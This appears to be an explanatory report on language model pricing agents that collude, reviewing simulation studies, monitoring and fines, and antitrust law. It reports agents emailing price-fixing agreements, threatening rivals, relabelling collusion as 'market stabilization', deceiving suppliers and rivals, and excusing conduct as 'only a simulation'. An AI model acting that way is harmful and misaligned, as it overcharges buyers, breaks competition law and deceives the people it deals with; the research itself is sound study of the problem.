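Futurism reported the first of these cartels, and Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes the next models. Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than its predecessors. In one run it considered whether it might get into trouble, decided that "tacit price coordination isn't flagged as against rules here", emailed its agreement and raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 percent. Although the model called this tacit, an agreement by email is explicit collusion. It later noted that "the collusion held perfectly", and it often threatened rivals with a price war if they undercut the agreed price.

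Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) is the only report in the series that gives rates. In the company's internal business simulations, which are separate from the Arena, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to fix prices, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. Five Arena runs point in the same direction. Fable 5 made every proposal to collude, Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did.

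Part of the difference may be that Fable 5 sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8, which gave it more chances to propose a deal. But the share of its emails about coordination was also more than twice as high. Its reasoning shows that it understood the issue. In one run it ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a price agreement that could pass as "market stabilization".

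The July round shows how fragile an agreement can be. Claude Opus 5 competed with GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Sol suggested a minimum price but soon sold below it. According to the Ukrainian journalist Сизов's *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (2026), the models were paying $1.50 for a bottle of water, and Sol proposed charging at least $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol dropped its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. Opus 5 complained to Sol by email and then matched the lower price. Sol reported Opus 5 to the simulated management and demanded a penalty, but management never intervened.

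According to TechFeed, Sol finished that round with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200. Anthropic had just said that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behavior among its recent models. The two findings are compatible, since a model can be honest with its user and still agree on prices with a competitor.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (late September 2026) reports that none of the three models colluded, though all of them deceived their suppliers. Four games are weak evidence. A model that formed cartels in a third of its games, as Opus 4.8 did in the internal simulations, would have about a 20 percent chance of forming none in four games. The result also depends on the rivals. In its Arena games against Fable 5, Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to form cartels but started none, so it might not have colluded in a game where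 nobody proposed one.

Opponents and some details of the simulation also changed from round to round, which weakens the comparison across versions. The models often recognized that they were in a simulation, and some used this to excuse what they did, so a real deployment might turn out differently. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written that ethics mattered more than short-term gains. When Opus 4.8 declined to collude, it usually cited the risk of punishment instead, so it may behave differently where it expects none.

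Even with these reservations, the swings are hard to attribute to wording. Within eight months, one developer's models formed cartels, then did so less often, then more often, and then apparently not at all, although their instructions all pushed them towards the same goal. A firm that upgrades its model but keeps its prompt may therefore change its pricing more than it would by rewriting the prompt.

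## Writing the goal and forbidding collusion

A firm usually can't retrain the model it uses, but it can quickly rewrite the instructions to state the goal more precisely or to forbid collusion. Researchers have tried versions of both, and the results range from almost no effect to prices so low that the sellers barely covered their costs.

### What "maximize long-run profit" leaves open

For a seller with no rival, the goal of maximizing long-run profit has one correct price, which is about 1.80 in the market that Fish and colleagues used. With a rival, the same wording no longer determines a price. An agent at the monopoly price should cut it if it expects its rival not to react, and keep it if it expects a cut to start a long price war. Each choice maximizes long-run profit under its own assumption, and the instructions don't specify which reaction to expect.

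Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study sellers of the same good, which costs nothing to produce. In each round, sellers choose prices between 0 and 1, and the cheapest seller gets all the buyers. The threat of retaliation can keep every seller at 1, but prices near 0 and anywhere in between can also be stable. Collina and colleagues also apply the model to language model agents, because deployers instruct these agents to pursue long-run reward.

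Instructions that fit such different outcomes are underspecified, so something else must determine what the agent does. This may be a habit from training, a price limit in the prompt, or a passing remark about profitability. P1 and P2 both leave open how the rival will react, and each adds a hint that makes one kind of play more natural. Underspecification explains why such a hint can matter without making the agent disobey anyone, but not how a given model will respond to it.

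A deployer who wanted competitive prices could fill the gap by telling the agent to assume that its price today has no influence on its rival's price tomorrow. The agent could still care about the long run, such as whether customers come back, but it would have no reason to avoid a profitable price cut. Two agents that followed this rule well would gradually lower their prices to 1.473. None of these experiments tested such an instruction.

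### Horizon, rivals' prices and hard limits

A shorter horizon is the easiest change to write, but its effect has varied greatly between models. It also discourages an agent from doing things a manager wants, such as charging a modest price to keep a regular customer.

Withholding the rival's prices works differently, because a price cut can only provoke a response if the rival notices it. Keppo and colleagues add this to their condition for stable collusion. If the rival notices a cut with probability *ρ*, a shared price is stable when

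$$\delta \;\ge\; \frac{\pi^d-\pi^c}{\pi^d-\pi^c+\rho\,(\pi^c-\pi^*)}$$

With the figures for the monopoly price, the required discount factor is 0.39 if the rival notices every cut, 0.56 if it notices half of them and 0.87 if it notices one in ten. Patient firms can therefore collude unless monitoring is very poor. A firm that sets prices daily, with a discount factor of 0.9997, would be deterred from cutting its price even if its rival noticed only one cut in 5,000.

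Keppo and colleagues tested this by hiding the rival's past prices from one of two patient agents. Over ten runs on DeepSeek-R1, the average price fell from 1.801 to 1.576. In one run they detail, the agent without the data held its price at 1.60, and the other noticed and undercut it at 1.55. By the demand formula, the first firm would earn about 24.8 per round and the second 27.7, compared with 32.7 each when both agents see everything. Hiding the data would cost the deployer about a quarter of its profit and its rival about 15 percent.

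The effect was much weaker on GPT-5-mini, where the average price fell only from 2.312 to 2.087. The restriction was also incomplete, because demand never fluctuated and an agent could have detected a rival's price cut from its own sales. If both firms charge 1.80 and one cuts its price by ten cents, the other's sales fall from 40.8 to 34.0.

A third option is to have ordinary software enforce a maximum price. Fish and colleagues only discouraged high prices in the prompt, but they note that commercial repricing tools let sellers set real limits. If both firms had a maximum of 1.60, each would earn at most about 27.2 when both charged it. A good maximum is hard to choose outside an experiment. Researchers can calculate the competitive price because they wrote the demand formula, but a manager would have to guess. A good guess can also go out of date. If the cost per unit rose from 1.00 to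 1.20, the competitive price would rise to 1.65, and the limit would force both firms to charge less than that.

The prompt should probably not state the limit. Some models' opening price appears to be the midpoint of the range they are given, so a visible maximum could influence the price.

A deployer could also take the choice of price away from the language model and give it to a program with a narrower goal. Economists call a program "no-regret" if it earns, on average, nearly as much as the best single fixed price would have earned against the prices its rivals actually charged. Collina and colleagues use such programs to represent people who set prices by hand. They prove that if one seller with no more than the median profit switches to a no-regret strategy in a market with *N* sellers, the average market price falls to at most

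$$\frac{\ln N+1}{N}$$

On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 the highest possible, this limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. With two sellers, then, prices can stay high after the switch. They can also stay high in a market of any size if the other agents adapt their strategies to the seller that switched. Because the original arrangement was stable, that seller gains little or nothing by switching and would need some other reason to do it.

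In a similar experiment with two firms, Keppo and colleagues paired a patient language model agent with a pretrained Q-learning program. The two never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds. In the last round, the lower of their prices averaged 1.506 when the program had stopped learning and 1.583 when it was still learning, both well below the 1.801 for two language model agents.

### A ban that nearly wiped out profits

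These options all restrict the agent indirectly. Keppo and colleagues also tested the most direct restriction, an instruction to avoid collusion that didn't explain how. They gave it to pairs of GPT-5-mini agents and ran each condition five times.

| Pair of agents | Average price without the ban | Average price with the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Both patient | 2.312 | 1.044 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.999 | 1.052 |
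| Both short-sighted | 1.046 | 1.033 |
| One agent without the rival's past prices | 2.087 | 1.444 |

The ban ended the high prices, but in three of the four conditions it pushed prices almost down to cost. At a common price of 1.044, each firm earns about 2.2 per round, a tenth of its profit under ordinary competition, so a manager who saw these results would probably delete the ban from the instructions.

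A firm can avoid collusion without charging as little as possible, since independent competition in this market leads to a price of 1.473. The agents apparently didn't distinguish between the two. GPT-5-mini had also reacted in an extreme way when the researchers changed its horizon, so the size of the effect may be peculiar to this model.

The last row is the exception, with an average only 2 percent below the competitive price, possibly because an agent that cannot see its rival's price cuts cannot lower its own price to follow them.

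### A warning and a written ban with less effect

Garra tested a milder text on DeepSeek-V3.1, telling agents that "This market is monitored by an antitrust regulator" and that a lasting pattern of supracompetitive prices might lead to intervention or penalties, though no penalty ever came. With seven runs per wording, the average price under P1 fell from 1.730 to 1.582 and the collusion index from 0.569 to 0.242. Six of the seven runs still ended above the competitive price.

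Under P2, the warning instead raised the average price from 1.398 to 1.453, and four runs ended above the competitive price, up from two. Both groups moved toward 1.473, so the agents may have taken the warning as a reminder that a normal price exists, not only as pressure to charge less. The gap between P1 and P2 shrank from 0.33 to 0.13 and was no longer statistically significant, although a test with seven runs per group could easily miss a gap of that size.

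The warning may have hardly changed how much talk of price wars there was per run. Garra reports a drop from 1,610 sentences to 503 under the warning, but the 503 come from 14 runs and the 1,610 appear to come from all 42 runs without a warning. If so, the rate was 36 sentences per run with the warning and 38 without it.

The most discouraging result for written bans comes from a market in which firms choose quantities. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, adapted it from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. Two firms each make the same two products, and the more they produce of one, the lower its price. Each firm has one product that costs it 40 per unit and another that costs it 50, and the cheaper product is different for each firm. With the parameters that Lin and colleagues reported, the main outcomes are:

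| | Output of the cheaper product, per firm | Output of the other product, per firm | Price | Profit per firm and round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | 46.7 | 26.7 | 63.33 | 1,444 |
| Each firm keeps to its own product | 60 | 0 | 70 | 1,800 |

The second outcome is called market division. The firms don't need to talk to achieve it, since each can see that the other has left a product alone.

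Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared firms with no rule, firms with a written ban in their prompts, and firms that a program monitored and fined. The ban listed three prohibited practices: coordinating output with competitors, dividing the market, and restricting production to raise prices. It also told agents that their decisions might be monitored. Each condition had 90 runs, spread over three models and the three pairings of different models. The researchers graded each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much firms specialized and how strongly one firm dominated each product.

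| | No rule | Written ban | Monitoring and fines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average grade, GPT-5 Mini | 2.93 | 3.60 | 2.07 |
| Average grade, Grok-4 Fast | 3.20 | 2.40 | 1.53 |
| Average grade, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.80 | 2.73 | 1.93 |

With the ban, severe cases fell from 45 to 40, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Grok's grade improved, and GPT-5 Mini's got worse.

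### Why the bans had such different effects

GPT-5 Mini appears in both experiments. When collusion was banned, it dropped its prices almost to cost in one market but divided up the other more thoroughly than it had without the ban, so the choice of model can't be the main explanation for the different results.

A ban on collusion is easier to obey in some markets than in others. An agent that sets a single price can comply in one obvious way, by charging less, but an agent with two products has no equally obvious move. The ban on market division rules out specializing in one product while leaving the other to the competitor. Yet the firm is also instructed to choose the quantities that maximize its own profit, which even under full competition means making much more of the cheaper product. The agent would have to work out at what point sensible specialization becomes market division.

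The two studies also differ in that Keppo and colleagues looked at prices, while the grades in *Institutional AI* depend only on how production is divided. Lin and colleagues had found that agents often settled at about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other, which is severe collusion by the thresholds of Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues. But a total of 85 units of each product would sell for 57.50, below the competitive price of 63.33, and each firm would earn about 1,438, slightly less than under competition. Buyers in a run with the worst grade were therefore not necessarily overcharged, and a ban could lower prices without improving the grade.

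The evidence that bans fail is therefore weaker than the grades suggest. But a deployer could hardly rely on a ban when its effect ranges from nothing to a price war, depending on the market and the exact wording. Another reason for caution is that one of Andon Labs' vending machine agents ruled out price-fixing as illegal and later considered it under a different name.

### Fines, hidden damages and a third seller

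In the monitored condition of *Institutional AI*, a simple program checked every round for specialization, concentrated production and firms that acted in parallel. It first warned a firm, then fined it 35, 75 or 100 percent of its profit for the round, and could finally suspend it from the market. Over the 90 runs, the program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and it took no action in nine of them.

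Some of the improvement may be due to the notices rather than the fines. Every round, firms read what the program was monitoring and how they stood, and those in trouble also got advice such as "Diversify across commodities". A comparison with the same notices but no fines would have separated the two effects. The program also fined firms for much the same patterns the researchers later used to grade the runs, so agents could get a good grade by learning to avoid fines, regardless of what happened to prices.

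Garra removed this ambiguity by not telling the agents about the penalty at all. They saw only a lower profit. For each round in which a firm charged more than 1.473, the simulation added 15 percent of the total overcharge to that firm's account of damages, and the account shrank by 10 percent per round. The simulation then multiplied the account by a probability of detection, which depended mainly on average prices over the last 25 rounds, and deducted the result from the firm's profit. If both firms keep their price constant, the formula gives:

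| Shared price | Profit before the deduction | Deduction | Profit the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 | 22.3 | 0 | 22.3 |
| 1.65 | 28.9 | 2.0 | 26.9 |
| 1.80 | 32.7 | 8.8 | 23.9 |
| 1.925 | 33.75 | 16.3 | 17.4 |

With the penalty, the monopoly price no longer pays, but a common price of 1.65 still earns more than competition. Even so, P1 agents ended at an average price of only 1.508, with an index of 0.080. The penalty worked better than these payoffs would suggest, perhaps because it made high prices look disappointing before the agents had found the profitable prices in between. Garra searched the agents' plans for words such as "penalty" and "fine" and found no clear sign that the agents had noticed a regulator.

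In the last of the three interventions, Garra added a third seller that set its price at random between 1.43 and 1.52 each round. Its price did not depend on the others' behavior, so the other sellers could not threaten it or win its cooperation.

| Seven runs per wording | P1 average price | P1 index | P1 runs above the competitive price | P2 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.730 | 0.569 | 7 | −0.166 |
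| Warning | 1.582 | 0.242 | 6 | −0.044 |
| Hidden damages | 1.508 | 0.080 | 3 | −0.091 |
| Random third seller | 1.325 | −0.367 | 0 | −0.571 |

The figure of −0.367 exaggerates how low prices were, because adding a third seller makes the range that the index measures them against much narrower. The competitive price falls to 1.389 and the monopoly price for the two agents to 1.563. P1 agents charged about six cents less than the competitive price, which would be −0.14 on the scale of the other rows. Part of the fall from 1.730 also comes from the added competition, since even a perfect cartel of the two agents would have had to lower its price to 1.563.

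Adding a competitor lowers prices less if it is willing to keep prices high with the others. When Keppo and colleagues added a third patient agent to their DeepSeek market, the average price rose from 1.801 to 2.000, the monopoly price for three firms. Four agents charged 1.632 on average. With five agents, prices did not settle, and the lowest price in the last round averaged 1.514. Buyers were still paying around 15 percent more than the competitive price for five firms, which is about 1.31. Keppo and colleagues report a gap of only 3 percent because they use the competitive price for two firms.

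A deployer can't write hidden damages or a random competitor into a prompt. A firm could deduct notional damages from the profits it reports to its own agent, but it would need to know the competitive price to calculate them. The random competitor has to be a real third business with goods to sell. Garra considers the damages more practical for a regulator, but stresses that the results come from a single model and a formula with hand-picked numbers.

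### Which wording would firms choose?

Whether a deployer wants to write competitive instructions depends on how they affect its profit. Fish and colleagues provide some evidence from 21 runs in which they set a P1 agent against a P2 agent. The P2 agent earned more than its rival (p < 0.0001), but both firms still earned more than the competitive profit.

Fish and colleagues plot these runs individually but give no average profits for them, so a table of what a firm earns with each wording has gaps:

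| Profit per round | Rival uses P1 | Rival uses P2 |
|---|---|---|
| Own agent uses P1 | Close to 33.75 | Above 22.3, but less than the rival |
| Own agent uses P2 | More than the rival | 28.6 |

A firm that cares about its own profit should choose between P1 and P2 by comparing the two entries in each column, and a difference of a few cents in the mixed runs could change the answer. So the fact that P2 beats P1 whenever the two meet is not enough to conclude that firms will choose P2.

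Suppose that in a mixed market the P1 agent charges 1.80 and the P2 agent charges 1.70. By the demand formula, they would earn about 27.2 and 35.5. A firm would then earn more with P2 whichever its rival chose, making 35.5 instead of 33.75 against P1 and 28.6 instead of 27.2 against P2. Both firms would therefore choose P2 and earn 28.6, although each would have earned 33.75 if both had chosen P1. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and here it would benefit buyers.

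Now suppose the P1 agent charges 1.75 instead, so that the profits are about 29.0 and 33.0. P1 would then be the slightly better choice against a P2 rival, and probably also against a P1 rival. Firms would drift toward the wording that produces the highest prices, without a dilemma to keep prices down for buyers. Other cases are also possible. For example, each firm could do best by copying the other's wording, and the outcome would then depend on which wordings they started with.

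A firm's incentives may differ from phrase to phrase. In the rough profit figures for patient and short-sighted agents, a firm earned more with the long-run wording whatever its rival did. A ban on collusion is probably even less attractive than the short-sighted wording, and Keppo and colleagues note that firms may have no incentive to add one. However, they gave the ban to both agents, so it is unknown how much profit a firm would lose if its rival had no such ban.

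Managers may also mistakenly judge an agent by whether it outperforms a competitor. Such a manager would pick P2 after a mixed run, even if switching had lowered the firm's own profit. Others may not compare wordings at all. Fish and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share ready-made chatbots, including some for pricing. If competing sellers pick the same popular chatbot, they will have identical instructions.

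### Instructions that a program wrote

Firms increasingly use software to improve their prompts. A program called an optimizer runs an agent, rewrites its instructions based on the results, and repeats the process. The firm sets only the target, and if that target is profit, nothing in the process favors wording that encourages competition.

Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, tested where this leads, using GPT-5.2. Two agents each sold one product in four simulated markets, for 30 rounds per market. Their basic prompt told them to maximize profit and explore a wide range of prices. A second block of text, shared by both agents, started empty. After each of three passes through the markets, another language model read each agent's record in turn and revised the shared text.

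Tian took precautions against hidden messages. The optimizer could use only plain characters and had to avoid specific prices, so it had to write general advice rather than tell both agents to charge 1.90.

The agents charged supracompetitive prices before any optimization, but these were unstable. With the optimized text, prices became more stable and profits more evenly split. Each firm's profit also moved closer to what it would earn under a monopoly (p = 0.0303 for the change from the original text to the third revision). Total profit did not change significantly.

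Those last two results are compatible because an even split brings both firms closer to the target. Suppose the monopoly profit is 33.75 each and the firms earn 40 and 20, which are 6.25 and 13.75 away from it. If they earn 30 each, the total is the same, but both are only 3.75 away. The optimizer may therefore have made the colluding firms' profits more equal without raising their total profit or the prices buyers pay. The p-value also rises to about 0.09 after a standard correction for the three revisions that Tian could have compared with the original.

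The agents behaved similarly in four new markets with different demand, so the text's effect was not specific to the markets where it was developed. The text contains nothing about cooperation. The first revision advises agents to consider their price relative to competitors' and to watch for sudden drops in demand. The second adds that when competitors' prices drift upward, it is often best to "ratchet" upward too and keep a steady discount. The third recommends avoiding ties, not being the most expensive seller, and abandoning unsuccessful experiments quickly.

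A manager could approve any of this as ordinary sales advice, and much of it sounds competitive. But if both firms follow the rule about rising prices, each increase by one encourages the other to raise its price too, and the advice to end experiments quickly makes both firms less likely to discover a profitable price cut. Tian did not test the pieces of advice separately, so it is unclear which made prices steadier.

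The setup also resembles one consultant advising both competitors. The optimizer received both firms' records and wrote one text for both, and its objective was to raise their combined profit, as a monopolist's would be. A software vendor with several customers in the same market could be in that position. A firm that optimized its own prompt against an independent rival would favor any wording that took sales from that rival, and might well end up with wording closer to P2.

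## Who answers for collusion that nobody asked for

When Garra gave P1 to pairs of agents on DeepSeek-V3.1, the average price was 1.73, compared with 1.473 under competition. If both firms charge that price, each sells about 43 units per round, and its buyers pay roughly 11 more in total than they would for the same units at the competitive price. If this happened in a real market, buyers could reasonably ask who should answer for it, even though no manager had wanted it. The obvious candidate is the deployer, and the argument for holding it responsible has four premises:

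1. The firm chose the words.
2. The words raised the price.
3. The firm could have foreseen that they might.
4. The firm could have avoided it at a reasonable cost.

There is also an unstated premise that a price above the competitive level wrongs the buyers. People rarely blame a shopkeeper for charging what customers will pay, but buyers normally have some protection because a rival can profit by charging less. If both firms' agents pass up that profit for hundreds of rounds, buyers lose that protection even though nobody decided to remove it. This supports a fairly modest responsibility for each firm, which is to be able to explain its prices and to change its instructions once it learns that they keep prices high. Whether a firm also deserves blame depends on what it knew.

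### Choosing the words and causing the price

A manager who writes P1 chooses a sentence about profitability and leaves the prices to a program. Some managers don't even write the sentence, because they copy a template or let an optimizer produce it. Letting a program set prices based on a short text is still a choice, and so is leaving a default text in place. A firm that hires a pricing manager doesn't choose every price either, but it answers for what the manager charges. This comparison supports responsibility for the decision to delegate better than it supports responsibility for the particular phrase.

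Attributing a higher price to the wording is harder, because models also differ in the prices they tend to set. In the experiments with P1 and P2, prices were lowest with P2 on DeepSeek-V3.1, at 1.398, and highest with P1 on GPT-4, at roughly 1.925, a difference of 0.527. If the wording changes first, it accounts for 0.332 of the increase, or 63 percent. If the model changes first, the wording accounts for 0.236, or 45 percent. Neither order is more correct, so the experiments can't determine how much of the increase is due to the wording.

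This doesn't help the deployer much, because the deployer normally chose the model too. It matters more when the deployer has to share responsibility with the model's developer, or when the model charges high prices however the prompt is worded, in which case the deployer's mistake was using the model at all.

The price also depends on the rival's agent, which the firm didn't choose. In Jun Yeong Lee's markets, firms using DeepSeek colluded far more alongside firms using Gemini than among themselves, with the same instructions. Collusion is therefore partly a matter of luck for the deployer, but ordinary morality often holds people responsible for outcomes that depend partly on luck. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for hitting a child, even if another driver sped just as fast on an empty street and hit no one. A firm also always controls its own price and can lower it whatever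 its rival does.

### The merchant who asked first

Wording is innocuous partly because nobody can predict its effect by reading it, but a firm can still foresee the risk. Similarly, a restaurant owner who can't tell by looking which oyster will make a guest ill still has a reason to check where the oysters come from. Whether a deployer should answer for collusion depends on whether it had reason to suspect that a harmless-looking prompt could raise prices.

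Fish and colleagues describe a merchant who doesn't want to collude and asks the model whether it would. In October 2024, they asked GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT, whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers or form a cartel. The answer began, "No, I won't help you collude with other sellers or form a cartel." It added that price coordination is illegal and unethical in many jurisdictions, and offered help with setting "fair and competitive prices independently". Several competing merchants could get this assurance, use the model in good faith and still end up with supracompetitive prices.

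Fish and colleagues see the answer as sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The answer may also be true but irrelevant. The question was about colluding with other sellers and forming a cartel, and the answer was about working together on prices. Neither covered an agent that keeps its price high on its own because it expects trouble from a price cut. The model also answered in a chat window, without P1, a market record or notes from earlier rounds, so its answer was a poor test of the agent that would set the prices.

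Asking an agent whether it will collude is still evidence of good faith. A small seller in 2024 had little reason to know that a model's description of its own behavior is unreliable, and could fairly claim to have been more careful than most. An airline with a pricing department has a weaker excuse, since it wouldn't accept a job applicant's promise of honesty in place of an audit. But asking also shows that the merchant had thought of the risk, so if the agent then charges well above the merchant's old prices for months, its assurance no longer justifies leaving it alone.

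### What publication changes

Fish and colleagues released the first version of their paper in January 2024. A deployer who wrote something like P1 a month earlier could hardly have known about the risk. By late 2026, similar experiments had covered more than a dozen models, and Fish and colleagues had presented theirs in a seminar series on cartels at the European Commission's competition department. In *AI and collusion* (2026), the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) warned of new forms of collusion and told businesses to make sure they understand the technology behind their commercial decisions.

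In December 2025, two software engineers described a small experiment with Google's Gemini in an article for general readers, *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?* (Jain and Kiran, 2025). Two firms each chose how much to make of two products. One prompt used aggressive language, such as "dominate the market", and the other asked for profit "through efficient decision-making". Each firm specialized in one product after two rounds with the efficiency wording, but only partly by round five with the aggressive wording.

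Ten rounds per prompt are very weak evidence, and some specialization is efficient if the firms' costs differ. But if the result held up, it would be awkward for a legal department, because a lawyer reviewing the prompts would probably cross out "dominate" and approve "efficient", the wording that led the agents to divide the market faster.

Published research lets a deployer foresee the general risk, but rarely the size of the effect on its own model and in its own market. The most specific lesson is probably that a reminder about undercutting tends to lower profits, as it did on most of the models Lee and Park tested. A firm that uses new, untested wording today can still claim that it didn't know the price would rise, but it is harder to claim that it had no reason to find out. How much this counts against a firm should depend on its size, since few small traders read economics papers.

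Published results also show managers how to raise prices. A manager who reads that P1 led to near-monopoly profits and picks it for that reason has designed the outcome, so the case falls outside the broad definition of algorithmic collusion, but the manager's responsibility is much clearer.

### What counts as a reasonable cost

Replacing P1 with P2 takes a minute. It may also reduce the deployer's profit, since P2 led to lower prices. But profit that a firm loses only because buyers no longer overpay shouldn't count as a cost of avoiding the harm, because it is the same money the buyers were losing.

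The objection is stronger when a change pushes profit below the competitive level, as P2 did on DeepSeek-V3.1 and as Keppo and colleagues' ban on collusion did on GPT-5-mini. Buyers have no claim to prices that low. A firm would therefore have to test different wordings to find one that avoids both extremes, and a small merchant may not be able to afford much testing.

Together, the premises make a good case against a large firm that deploys an agent today, never checks how its wording affects the agent, and profits from the result. But the case is poor against a small seller who used the same words in early 2024, asked the model about collusion, and got a reassuring answer.

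### Why independent high pricing is usually lawful

A firm that is clearly morally responsible for collusion may still have broken no law. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Courts therefore look for an agreement, or what the Supreme Court called "a meeting of minds" in *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984). Similar prices alone don't prove an agreement. Since 2007, a complaint in federal court has also had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct.

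EU law prohibits agreements between firms and also "concerted practices", a looser category. The EU's Court of Justice defined these in 1972 as coordination in which firms knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. This usually requires some contact, direct or through a third party. The court has also held that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do or are likely to do. Two P1 agents that read and respond to each other's posted prices therefore appear to be acting lawfully.

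One practical reason for this restraint is that competitors often raise prices together because their costs have gone up. Another is that it is unclear what a court should order a firm to do if there was no agreement to end. The American antitrust scholar Donald Turner argued in 1962 that a court can't sensibly tell a firm to ignore how its rivals will react, because any reasonable manager takes that into account. The court would instead have to set the price itself.

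Turner's objection is less convincing for language model agents, because a deployer can tell an agent to assume that its price won't affect its rival's, even if a human manager couldn't ignore that effect. A court could at least order a firm to write such an instruction.

Lawyers currently consider it difficult to sue over such pricing. *Algorithmic Price-Fixing*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, explains that people may set up an algorithm to follow competitors' prices and fully expect parallel prices, but without an actual agreement there is often nothing to sue over. Fish and colleagues quote the economist Timo Klein, who warned in 2020 that firms whose programs learn to collude "may not even be aware" of the strategy, which would make prosecution very difficult.

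### Shared tools and separate agents in "Old Crime, New Code"

Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Department of Justice, applied the agreement requirement to pricing software in *Old Crime, New Code*, a May 2026 speech in San Francisco. He stressed that the speech did not make law or preview a theory for bringing charges.

Most of the speech is about tools that competitors share. Lawyers compare such an arrangement to a wheel, with the software company as the hub and its customers as the spokes. Each customer's contract with the hub may be an ordinary business deal. A price-fixing conspiracy among competitors also requires a rim, which is an agreement among the customers. If they have such an agreement, courts can condemn the arrangement without studying its effects on the market, and criminal charges become possible.

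Courts have reached different results on this point. In December 2024, a federal court in Seattle allowed a suit over Yardi Systems' software to proceed. Two other federal courts dismissed suits over hotel pricing software, mainly because the plaintiffs had not alleged an agreement among the competing hotels.

Glad argued that a language model could also be a hub. If two competitors enter confidential information about prices or capacity into the same model, and each understands that its data will influence the prices recommended to the other, the antitrust analysis would begin with that understanding. Glad added that most AI providers train their models on users' inputs by default, so competitors who know this could use a model to pass information to each other.

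Glad said much less about agents, mentioning only a conspirator who uses an autonomous agent to coordinate with others, or with the others' agents, and arguing that intent lies in a person's choice to feed such a system and depend on its output. People who already conspire can't escape liability by delegating the work. Glad did not discuss firms that instruct their agents separately and have no contact except through public prices.

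The speech's best-known line, "'The model did it' is not compliance", comes from a passage on how companies should supervise their tools. It is a good reply to a firm that doesn't know what data its pricing software shares. But with two independent P1 agents, the lack of an agreement would still be a problem for a prosecutor, however poorly the firms had supervised them.

### The RealPage settlements

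The main example in the speech was RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords. The Justice Department sued the company in August 2024 and proposed a settlement in November 2025. A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). According to the broadcaster WSOC-TV, RealPage did not have to admit wrongdoing.

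The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms. With limited exceptions, RealPage may no longer use competing landlords' nonpublic data when its software generates a rent. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. Its current models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state. This rule applies to training, though Glad's speech describes it as a limit on reporting. Landlords must be free to reject a recommended rent, and any limit on price changes must apply equally to increases and decreases.

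Under these rules, the software can still use a landlord's own data and public information. The agents in the pricing experiments used only their own sales and profits, plus both firms' posted prices, so they would have met the main condition on data. They could reach high prices without the information sharing that the settlement is meant to stop.

The department's second claim, which is closer to the case of prompts, was that landlords had agreed with RealPage to use software they knew was designed to align their prices. Landlords and the company used a phrase about a rising tide to describe how rents would move. Because of the settlement, no trial will test this claim against RealPage in the federal government's case.

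Renters' class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators ended in October 2026 with court-approved settlements of nearly $360 million (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). Several states say the federal settlement doesn't resolve their own claims (Law360, *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*). In the District of Columbia, a judge has cancelled the March 2027 trial date (Law360, *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*).

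### California, Britain and the EU

California's Assembly Bill 325 is the broadest American law that might apply to shared prompts. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. A companion law, Senate Bill 763, raised criminal fines for companies to $6 million and added civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025).

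*Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025), a notice to gasoline companies from the state's Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, quotes the law's main provisions. The law defines a "common pricing algorithm" as "any methodology" used by two or more persons that draws on competitor data to set or influence a price. The quoted definition does not require the data to be confidential, so if sellers share a prompt template that feeds rivals' posted prices to a language model, the template could well qualify.

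But using such an algorithm is illegal only as part of a conspiracy, or if someone coerces another person into adopting the recommended price. Two firms that independently follow their agents' prices neither conspire nor coerce anyone. The bill's official analysis, quoted in Paul, Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms*, adds that businesses using "their own proprietary pricing tools remain unaffected".

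The larger change may be that a case is easier to start. A complaint under California's antitrust law now has to make a conspiracy plausible, but it doesn't have to include facts that tend to rule out independent action. In *AB 325 and SB 763*, the lawyers Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith say the law prohibits the same conduct as before but lowers the pleading standard. Connecticut also restricts certain pricing tools that use competitor data, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*.

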